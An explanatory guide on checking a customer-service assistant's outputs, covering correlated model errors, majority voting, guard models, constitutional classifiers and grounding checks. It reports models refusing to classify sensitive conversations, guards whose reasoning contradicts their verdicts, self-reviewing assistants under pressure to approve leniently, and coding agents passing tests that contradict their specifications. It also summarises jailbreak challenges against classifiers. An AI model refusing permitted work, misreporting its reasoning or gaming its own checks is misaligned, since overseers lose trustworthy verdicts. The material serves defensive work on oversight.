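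A theorem in the same paper gives the limit on accuracy. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the proportion of cases in which factors common to all the voters make each one more likely to be wrong than right. Taking a majority vote over repeated samples from one model therefore improves accuracy on some questions and reduces it on others. For example, a vote of five samples raises accuracy from 60% to 68% on a yes-or-no question that the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to 32% on one that it usually gets wrong.

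### Independently written programs with the same faults

Software engineers used voting before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter selects the majority output. No version is treated as authoritative, as a reference implementation would be. Advocates of the method assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

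*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

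Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities shared faults. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

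Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places, and that testing may remove one-off slips but leave common misconceptions. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied one problem and concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

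Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The same fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

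Voting still reduced failures on average. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of the failures behind the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs can outvote it. Voting helped much less with faults that the programs shared. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times.

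### How often language models share mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

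Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer keys, which would cause several models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But a tempting wrong option still makes a vote less reliable, regardless of why it is tempting.

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Kim and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who reached the same conclusion with a different measure. An operator who replaces every voter with a better model can therefore expect the voters to make fewer mistakes but to have a larger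 proportion of them in common.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that when models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which one. Part of the gap between the majority and the best model probably came from giving weak models the same vote as the strongest.

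*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. This is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports the measurements closest to output checking. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected items with known answers, such as mathematical solutions and short programs. Their statistical model assumes that each vote depends on whether a hidden score is above or below a cut-off, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. For repeated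 samples from the same model, the median ρ was 1.00, and majority voting over three samples brought almost no benefit.

For a group of equally accurate voters with the same correlation between every pair, the error rate of an unlimited number of them is

ε = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If each voter is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14% and then stops falling. Real groups aren't this uniform, but different models clearly add something that repeated samples of one model often don't.

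*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), in which models vote on behalf of people, also finds that repetition adds little. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people. Using five runs instead of one made no detectable difference to the error for the worst-represented group.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used repeated sampling to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without an error. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that errs on average once in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of getting them all right.

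MAKER asks a fresh copy of the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that determines every move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER samples until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes, counting two answers as the same only if they match exactly. If each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

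1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, requiring a lead of one vote gives almost no chance of completing the whole puzzle. A lead of two gives about a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and every move was correct.

MAKER also discards any answer that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens, and draws another. The researchers had noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its answer tends to be long or malformed, and accuracy fell to around 90% once answers passed about 700 tokens. Such answers were too rare to affect average accuracy much. But when the researchers kept long answers and repaired malformed ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would explain. Discarding those answers removed some of these shared errors.

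Voting was informative on this task because the model was nearly always right and rarely made the same mistake twice. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. In the published wrong answers, the model had misread which end of a list represented the top of a peg.

Li and Hai's models were judging whether something was correct, and a model that misjudges a question tends to repeat the mistake. In MAKER, GPT-4.1-mini was following explicit instructions, and its errors were mostly slips. Temperature doesn't explain the difference, since Li and Hai sampled at 0.7 and MAKER almost always at 0.1. The puzzle also suits voting unusually well, because under the strategy every move has exactly one right answer, which an ordinary program could calculate.

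### Votes on open-ended text

Replies to customers rarely match word for word, so an exact-match vote would reject nearly all of them. Longer replies are also more likely to contain an error. If a reply makes 20 independent statements and each has a 95% chance of being correct, only 36% of replies are entirely correct. Similarly, Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost of a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of steps each vote covers. They expect open-ended work, such as devising a strategy, to be harder for their method, partly because the answers no longer match exactly.

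A second model could judge whether two replies mean the same thing, but its mistakes would then affect the count. A model can also replace the count. *Hallucination to Consensus* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CANDOR, a system that writes tests for Java programs. Several reasoning models separately review each proposed expected result against a description of the program, and another model combines their reviews and corrects the test. Removing this panel lowered the share of correct expected results by at least 6.7 percentage points, so the panel seems useful, but one model makes the final decision rather than a majority.

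The shop could more simply vote only on the parts of a reply that matter most. A program could extract the number of days, the event that starts the period and whether the reply promises money, then compare each across five replies. The vote would miss any false statement outside those three fields.

### Setting up a vote

Before using voting, the shop should check whether the outputs it would compare tend to be wrong on the same messages. It can run the model twice on 500 messages that staff have already classified. If each run misclassifies 50 of them, about five would be wrong in both runs if the errors were independent. If 45 are wrong in both, more samples from that model won't help much. The same comparison works for two different models. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family on shared errors once they adjusted for capability and task, so measuring the overlap is safer than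 assuming that a model from another family will make different mistakes.

Changing the prompt is an easier way to seek variety, but *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, didn't improve the vote in a mathematics competition.

If the shop uses three models from one company and two from others, the three can outvote the other two when they share a mistake. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, proposes voting within each family of related models first, then counting one vote per family. This discards information, so it helps only when models in the same family tend to make the same mistakes. For example, nine independent voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a wrong majority 2.0% of the time. Grouping them into threes and taking a majority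 of the three majorities raises that to 3.0%.

Five samples cost about five times as much as one, but a margin rule, which stops sampling once one answer leads by a set number of votes, can use samples more efficiently. If each sample is independently right 80% of the time, waiting for a lead of three takes 4.8 samples on average and gives the right answer 98.5% of the time, compared with 94.2% for a fixed five. Easy questions finish after three samples, and hard ones take more. The rule also needs a maximum number of samples, since a question on which the model is evenly divided could take many.

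When the vote decides whether to approve something, the threshold should depend on which error does more harm. Suppose five independent models each approve 80% of good refunds and 25% of bad ones. Requiring three approvals lets through 10% of the bad refunds and blocks 6% of the good ones. Requiring all five lets through 0.1% of the bad refunds but blocks 67% of the good ones. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the threshold based on how much harm each error does reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also allowing for errors the models share increased that reduction by 3 percentage points.

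Disagreement is often more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one voter is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that relied on it. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs stayed too far apart, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Each system had a safe state to fall back on, so it didn't have to determine which program was right. For the shop, the safe state is to hold the refund and ask a member of staff.

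Outputs may also disagree because the question is unclear. Ron and colleagues traced some of their programs' failures to an ambiguity in how the specification described angles. If messages like "These keep cutting out, what can you do?" regularly split the vote 3–2, the refund policy probably doesn't define what counts as a request. More samples won't settle that, so the head of customer service should decide and add the answer to the policy.

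## Guard models and the policies they apply

Once the head of customer service has decided what counts as a refund request and the definition is in the written policy, something has to apply it to every later reply. No fixed program can do this reliably for rules about meaning. A guard model can attempt it, and its success depends a lot on whether it learns the policy from labelled examples, learns it from training data generated from written rules, or reads it as text each time it checks a reply.

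### What a guard model receives and returns

A guard model usually needs the conversation as well as the text it has to classify, because "Yes, that's fine" is a correct reply to a customer who asks for a refund on day 12 and a wrong one on day 41. It also needs facts that the conversation doesn't contain, such as the delivery date. Having a validator count the days and pass the result to the guard model is safer than having the guard model do the arithmetic.

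A guard model's simplest output is a single word, safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), adds a risk level and a category of harm. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that also names the rule the text breaks and can write out its reasoning. PolicyLM, a small model from the company Musubi, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026). The shop then has to choose the score at which it blocks a reply.

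Researchers usually grade guard models by F1, which combines both kinds of error. If c is the number of unacceptable outputs the guard catches, m the number of misses and f the number of false alarms, then

F1 = 2c / (2c + m + f).

A guard that catches 40 of 50 bad replies and raises 10 false alarms scores 80/100, or 0.8. The good replies it correctly passes don't affect the score.

### A fixed list of harms

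In 2023, Llama Guard established the practice of training a language model on examples labelled under a fixed list of harms (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026, *LPG*). Meta has since published Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) groups ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Granite Guardian with the Llama Guard models.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy behind its labels. It infers a policy from what the flagged examples have in common, so it can learn the wrong rule, as with the leap-year labels that all fit "divisible by 4". A fixed list of categories also leaves out most of what a particular business cares about, so an ordinary content filter would have passed the Air Canada chatbot's false statement.

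Pasting a new policy into such a guard's prompt helps only a little. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own list of harms and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose Llama 4 model used as its baseline scored 0.44 with the same policy, so the safety training seems to have made the guard harder to adapt to a new policy.

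Shieldstral, a newer guard trained to accept different policies, had the opposite problem and flagged too many posts. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* claims that it outperforms models up to seven times its size, but with Bluesky's policy it flagged 34% of the random posts, while human reviewers judged only 2.7% unsafe. The general Mistral model flagged 10%. These were social-media posts, many with images, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot's replies. The F1 scores are imprecise because the sample had only about 27 unsafe posts, but chance can't explain Shieldstral's high flag rate.

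### Written rules turned into training data

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to train a guard from written rules without collecting thousands of real violations. It works in five steps:

1. Anthropic's researchers write a constitution, a list of principles that defines which classes of content to allow and which to forbid. For example, it allows recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas.
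2. Claude generates a large number of prompts and answers for every class, both allowed and forbidden.
3. The researchers vary these examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.
4. They train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. To reduce false alarms, they add a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor.
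5. The two classifiers run alongside the main model and block whatever they flag.

For the refund terms, the shop might define one class of replies that state the 30-day limit, another that promise exceptions, and a third that repeat a customer's mistake to correct it. The third class matters because a classifier trained without it could learn to block any reply containing "60 days". A generated example takes its label from its class, so nobody has to label it by hand, but some labels will be wrong. If the shop asks the model for replies that hint at flexibility and it writes "I'll check with a colleague", the classifier will learn to block a harmless sentence. Staff should read a sample from each class before training.

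Anthropic tested a prototype guard system by inviting outsiders to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants succeeded in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. With an improved version, 4.4% of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% on the unguarded model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

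The improved version did less well against people. In a public test in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one with what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, including an automatic grader that showed whether each attempt had worked. The result still shows that a low failure rate on generated attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop attacks people invent after seeing it.

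### A policy read at the time of use

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes as input a policy and the content to classify under it. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It follows Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI had built for its own use. OpenAI trained that tool by giving a model policies to apply and rewarding it when its verdict matched that of human experts.

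Suppose the shop's policy forbids promising refunds after day 30, and the assistant tells a customer on day 41, "Don't worry, we always make exceptions after the deadline." The process has four steps:

1. The shop's software sends the model the whole policy, the conversation and the reply.
2. The model writes out its reasoning. It might note that the reply concerns the refund period, that "always make exceptions" is a promise, and that no exception in the policy covers it.
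3. The model returns its conclusion in the format the shop asked for, such as "unacceptable, rule 2".
4. The shop's software decides what to do with that conclusion. If the verdict is wrong, a developer reads the reasoning, rewrites the unclear rule and runs the case again.

No step involves retraining, so a change from 30 days to 45 takes effect with the next reply.

DynaGuard (2025) similarly reads a list of rules in plain English, and can either answer at once or reason first. Its companion benchmark, DynaBench, includes rules such as "Never use emojis", which Zhang and colleagues consider closer to following instructions than to applying a safety policy. The training data for policy-reading guards needs to make the correct label depend on the policy. *SingGuard* does this by labelling the same content differently under different rules, so a model that ignores the rules can't get both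 labels right.

### Why one model scores 46% and 83%

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives three scores for each model. For the first, the model receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. The other two are F1 scores on public datasets, one that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to a chatbot.

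| Model | Every policy label right | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Much of the difference between 46% and 83% probably comes from the scoring. If a model is right 86% of the time on each of five policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each item had, so we can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy. The tests also use different items and policies, and F1 is a different measure from accuracy.

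In the first column, training a model to apply policies added 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller. The differences on the public datasets are small. They are also harder to interpret, because OpenAI applied its own policies to the 2022 data and a short prompt to ToxicChat. A model could lose points on these datasets by correctly applying a policy that differs from the one the original labellers had in mind.

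There is no common standard for evaluating guard models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, so the shop can't look up a better figure elsewhere. It needs a test set of its own replies, and should weight each labelling error by the harm it would do. If the shop blocks a reply for breaking any rule, a guard model that names the wrong rule does much less harm than one that finds no violation.

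### Rules that depend on other rules

Real policies have exceptions, and *SafePyramid* tests whether models can handle them. Zhang and colleagues used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies. The guard must list exactly the rules that the chatbot broke, typically five to seven.

The first level has about 16 rules that the guard can judge separately. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a broken rule, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. In the shop, "no refunds after day 30" might have an exception for late refunds that staff have approved, and a condition might require the reply to say who receives the money if the item was a gift. The third level rewrites the policy using invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge of safety.

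The researchers tested ten general models and five guard models. The table shows how often some of them found exactly the right set of rules. In the columns marked "one by one", the model judged a single rule at a time and was given the relevant exceptions and conditions.

| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts | Separate, one by one | Exceptions, one by one | Invented, one by one |
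|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| FlexGuard | – | – | – | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | – | – | – | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ShieldLM-14B | – | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

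Exact-match scores are lower than a guard's accuracy on individual rules. With 16 rules and independent errors, GPT-5.5's 54% corresponds to judging about 96% of rules correctly, and DynaGuard's 6.5% to about 84%. The answer key may also contain errors, since three language models set each label by majority vote. Experts reviewed only a sample and agreed with over 90% of it, and nobody measured how well people do the task.

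The drop from the first level to the second is harder to dismiss. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fell from 38.6% to 2.0% when the policy gained exceptions and conditions. Its score rose to 42.3% when it could judge each rule separately. So it can apply an exception but has trouble matching exceptions to the rules they affect. Judging rules separately takes about 29 calls per conversation at this level, and someone first has to match each rule with its exceptions.

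On separate rules, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated claims the chatbot had only quoted or rejected as the chatbot's own. On the second level, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. On the third level, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a condition as a broken rule instead of using it to judge the rule it modified.

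Some general models also refused to classify sensitive conversations. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases when given whole policies, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. The scores exclude these cases, but an operator would still need a verdict on each reply.

### Whether the guard uses the policy

A guard model can reach the right verdict by recognising content that looks generally harmful, without using the policy it was given. Li and colleagues tested for this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave that verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B did so in 36%, although its developers had trained it specifically to apply policies. Some of the remaining rules may have covered the same behaviour without being labelled as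 such, but that would have affected all three models.

They also reordered the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while that of the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B barely changed. The shop can run both tests on its own guard in an afternoon. For example, it could change the limit in the policy to 45 days and check whether a reply offering a refund on day 38 now passes.

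### When reasoning is worth its cost

Reasoning seems to help a guard model apply its policy, but it takes time. On two policy benchmarks, Qwen3-4B took an average of 0.24 seconds per item without reasoning and 8.4 seconds with it. Li and colleagues built LPG to get most of the benefit in less time. LPG reasons in ten internal steps, four on what the user wants and six on which rules apply. It uses the internal state from each step as input to the next, without turning it into words, then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". It is trained to match the internal states of a teacher model that does write out its reasoning.

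LPG took 0.75 seconds on average and was right 84.5% of the time, against 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Nearly all of that lead comes from one of the two benchmarks, whose training split LPG was trained on. On the other, an altered version of DynaBench, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%. A version of LPG that writes out its reasoning is a more useful comparison. It was less than one point more accurate on that benchmark and took almost five times as long.

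Other results suggest that some guards don't need to reason. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares two guards trained on the same examples, one with written reasoning and one without. The reasoning did not improve accuracy, and the guard without it used about a hundredth of the computation. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning can make a guard perform worse. On policies that the paper's own model hadn't seen in training, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 86.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and 77.7% at its highest, where it took 63 seconds per item. The scores alone don't show whether the model changed correct verdicts to wrong ones while reasoning or ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

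The difficulty of the policy probably explains much of this disagreement. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. In *SafePyramid*, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high made little difference on separate rules, but it added 5.5 points on rules with exceptions and 14.5 on rules with invented concepts, using a score that gives credit for near matches. A team whose policy is a few separate rules can start with a guard that answers directly and use reasoning only for rules with exceptions.

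*AdaGuard* automates this choice. For each rule, its guard first predicts whether the case is hard and reasons only if it is. This matched the F1 of reasoning about every rule (88.2% on the unseen policies) and cut the average time from 11.6 seconds to 7.5.

### Checking a reply against source documents

A grounding check tests whether documents support what a reply says. The documents serve as the specification, so the shop doesn't have to restate its refund terms as rules. The checker splits the reply into claims, finds the relevant passage for each, and has a model decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

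The reply "You have 30 days from delivery, and we'll send you a prepaid label" contains two claims. The shop's terms support the first but don't cover labels, so the checker can't confirm the second, though it may be true. The shop therefore has to decide what happens to unsupported claims. Blocking them all would also block "I'm sorry the headphones let you down", so the specification should list which kinds of claim need support. Promises, prices and deadlines are a sensible start.

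Grounding checks are suited to mistakes like the one in the Air Canada case, where the chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer. But they depend on finding the right passage in the right version of the document. If the shop's old terms allowed 60 days and are still in its files, the answer "You have 60 days" could pass because the old terms support it.

Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose the terms exclude opened earphones, and a customer has just said that she opened the box. The reply "You can get a refund within 30 days" agrees with one passage in the terms, so a checker that tests only the claims in the reply will accept it. The checker also has to determine whether the documents contain a condition that changes the answer for this customer.

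Long replies also give the checker more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, with each error independent of the others, it will block about 8% of correct replies that contain four claims. A model that compares a reply with a document may still rely on what it learned in training, as DynaGuard apparently did with its policies. An easy way to test for this is to change a number in the document and run the check again.

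### Judging with and without a reference answer

A model asked to grade an answer without a reference has to work out the correct answer itself or guess from how convincing the answer looks. In the voucher example, the correct refund for the headphones was $54. A judge that makes the equal-split mistake will accept $56 and reject $54. Suppose a judge calculates 70% of such refunds correctly and rejects any figure that differs from its own. It will reject 24 out of 80 correct replies. If the judge is given the correct refund, it only has to compare two numbers, which a validator could do without a model.

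A reference is more useful to a judge when correct answers vary in wording. Anthropic's public test graded attempts by having Claude compare each output with an answer to the same question from a model without safeguards, and decide whether the two shared enough detail. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. That estimate covers the grader's repeatability and refusals, so it doesn't show how often experts would have agreed with the grader.

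When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, the accuracy of three models fell by 12 to 20 percentage points, because the models passed almost everything. A model can hardly enforce rules it hasn't received. A policy is less specific than a reference answer, but a judge without a reference also lacks information it needs whenever the right answer depends on something particular to the shop.

A wrong or overly narrow reference answer makes the judge reject good answers, as happens in software tests. The judge may also fail to apply the standard it is given. In the earlier experiment, reversing the criterion left most verdicts unchanged. Reference answers are available mainly in tests, where someone has prepared them in advance. A live customer's question has no prepared answer, so a live check has to rely on records, documents and policy.

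### Writing a policy that a model can apply

When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's labels, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding each rule's scope and exceptions to the instructions roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

The table shows a policy for the rule that replies must agree with the published refund terms.

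| Part | Text for the guard model |
|---|---|
| Task | Judge only the assistant's latest reply. Use the earlier messages to understand it. |
| Definition | A refund statement is anything a customer would reasonably take to say whether, when or how they can get their money back. Repeating a customer's claim in order to correct it is not a refund statement. |
| Rule 1 | A refund statement must not give a refund period other than 30 calendar days from delivery. |
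| Rule 2 | A refund statement must not promise or suggest that a refund is available after that period. |
| Exception | Rule 2 does not apply if the case record supplied with the conversation shows that staff have approved a late refund on this order. A customer's claim that staff approved it is not enough. |
| Order of precedence | The exception overrides rule 2. The rules override the examples. If neither settles the case, answer "unclear". |
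| Acceptable | A customer asks whether she has 60 days. The reply is "Not 60, I'm afraid. It's 30 days from delivery." |
| Unacceptable | "Don't worry, we always make exceptions after the deadline." (rule 2) |
| Borderline, acceptable | On day 41: "It's past the 30 days, but I can pass your case to a colleague." This promises a review, not a refund. |
| Borderline, unacceptable | "We're usually flexible about the deadline." This suggests a late refund without promising one. (rule 2) |
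| Answer | Give "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "unclear", the number of the rule, and the words that break it. |

Several parts of the policy respond to mistakes that models made in the studies above. The definition addresses quoted and corrected claims, which misled GPT-5.5 in *SafePyramid*. The exception names the record that must show the approval, because a guard might otherwise apply the exception as soon as a customer mentions a manager. The policy leaves out the shop's other rules because a validator already checks the price cap, and a guard that reads fewer rules has fewer exceptions to match to them.

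The order of precedence matters because two models can apply the same policy but rely on different parts of it. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about whether a Bluesky post was rude or acceptable, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the study's researchers reviewed the models' disagreements and agreed only modestly on which decision was better (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

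Examples should include acceptable outputs as well as violations. Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing Bluesky's detailed rules with earlier moderation decisions, using ten posts for each harmful label but only ten safe posts in total. On random posts, Gemma 4 then caught 92% of the unsafe ones instead of 67%, but the proportion of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%. The mix of examples may partly explain this. Gemma also ran about 6.5 times slower with the examples than with the written policy, though much of the slowdown came from the images in the posts. Adding a few borderline cases to the written rules takes less computation than using a long file of precedents, and each case can settle a question that the rules leave open.

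Allowing a guard model to answer "unclear" gives it an alternative to guessing. If it gives that answer often, the replies it couldn't classify show which part of the policy needs rewriting.

### Trained-in and supplied policies compared

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy supplied with each request, and recommends considering such a classifier for more complex risks. Few shops have that many labels. If 50 of the assistant's 1,000 daily replies break a rule, collecting 10,000 real violations would take 200 days, and the policy may have changed by then. Generated examples avoid the wait but may not resemble the assistant's real replies.

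Reading the policy seems to work better when no guard has trained on it. On the unseen policies in *AdaGuard*, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 73.7%, DynaGuard about 79.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b up to 86.7%. Gemma 4, a general model not trained as a guard, did best with 88.8%. Kazemi Rad and colleagues used model-generated labels and tested only users' messages, so the ranking could be different for an assistant's replies. The result is still a good reason to try a general model with a well-written policy before adopting a specialist guard.

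Supplied policies are much faster to change. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner partly because updating a policy in production takes less time than retraining a classifier. OpenAI often releases a new model with a strict policy, then relaxes the policy as it learns about the actual risks. A classifier trained from a constitution is between the two, because the developer can edit the text quickly but must then generate new examples and retrain.

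Small classifiers with trained-in policies take less computation to run than models that read a policy. On the same hardware, Llama Guard 3 took 0.8 seconds per item and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took at least 8. However, Anthropic's classifiers, which have trained-in policies, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, or about 19% of the new total, while OpenAI's safety reasoning, which reads its policy, has taken up to 16% of total computation in some launches. OpenAI keeps its share down by having small classifiers choose what Safety Reasoner reviews. Small policy-reading models may also narrow the gap. Musubi claims that PolicyLM applies a policy in under 50 milliseconds, according to Cadena 3's *Musubi lanza un modelo de decisión AI para moderación de contenido*, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy on the shop's rules.

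Supplied policies are also easier to audit, because the shop can show a customer the exact text that the guard received and the rule that it cited, whereas a traditional classifier outputs only a label or a score. But the cited rule may not be the real reason for the verdict, as DynaGuard's response to deleted rules suggests. The guard's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of the reason either. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes guards that identify a harmful intention in their reasoning and then label the text safe. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply.

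The shop has few labelled violations and its terms change, so a supplied policy is the better starting point. The shop should store each reply with the policy version, the guard's verdict and any correction by staff. If the terms stay stable long enough, it can then train a smaller, faster classifier on the corrected verdicts.

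## Keeping the checker independent of the generator

A guard model with a clear policy can still be a weak check if it is too similar to the assistant it checks. The extreme case is an assistant that reviews its own replies and refund requests, which costs little and needs no second system.

### Why self-approval is weak evidence

Suppose the assistant counts the 30-day limit in working days. It will request a refund on day 38, and when it reviews the request, it will probably count working days again and miss that the request contradicts the shop's terms.

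An assistant that understands the terms may still check too little. If it overlooked earlier refunds when it wrote a request for a $48 refund, it may overlook them again when it reviews the request, and only compare the amount with the price. Sion and April point out that self-testing can be incomplete even when the work is correct. A coding agent can write a correct program but test only the behaviour it had in mind. If a later change breaks something else, those tests will still pass.

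An assistant that has to revise a request until its own review approves it may also be under pressure to review leniently, because a lenient review ends the task just as well as a better request does. The coding agents that Zhong and colleagues tested faced similar pressure, and often passed tests that contradicted their specifications.

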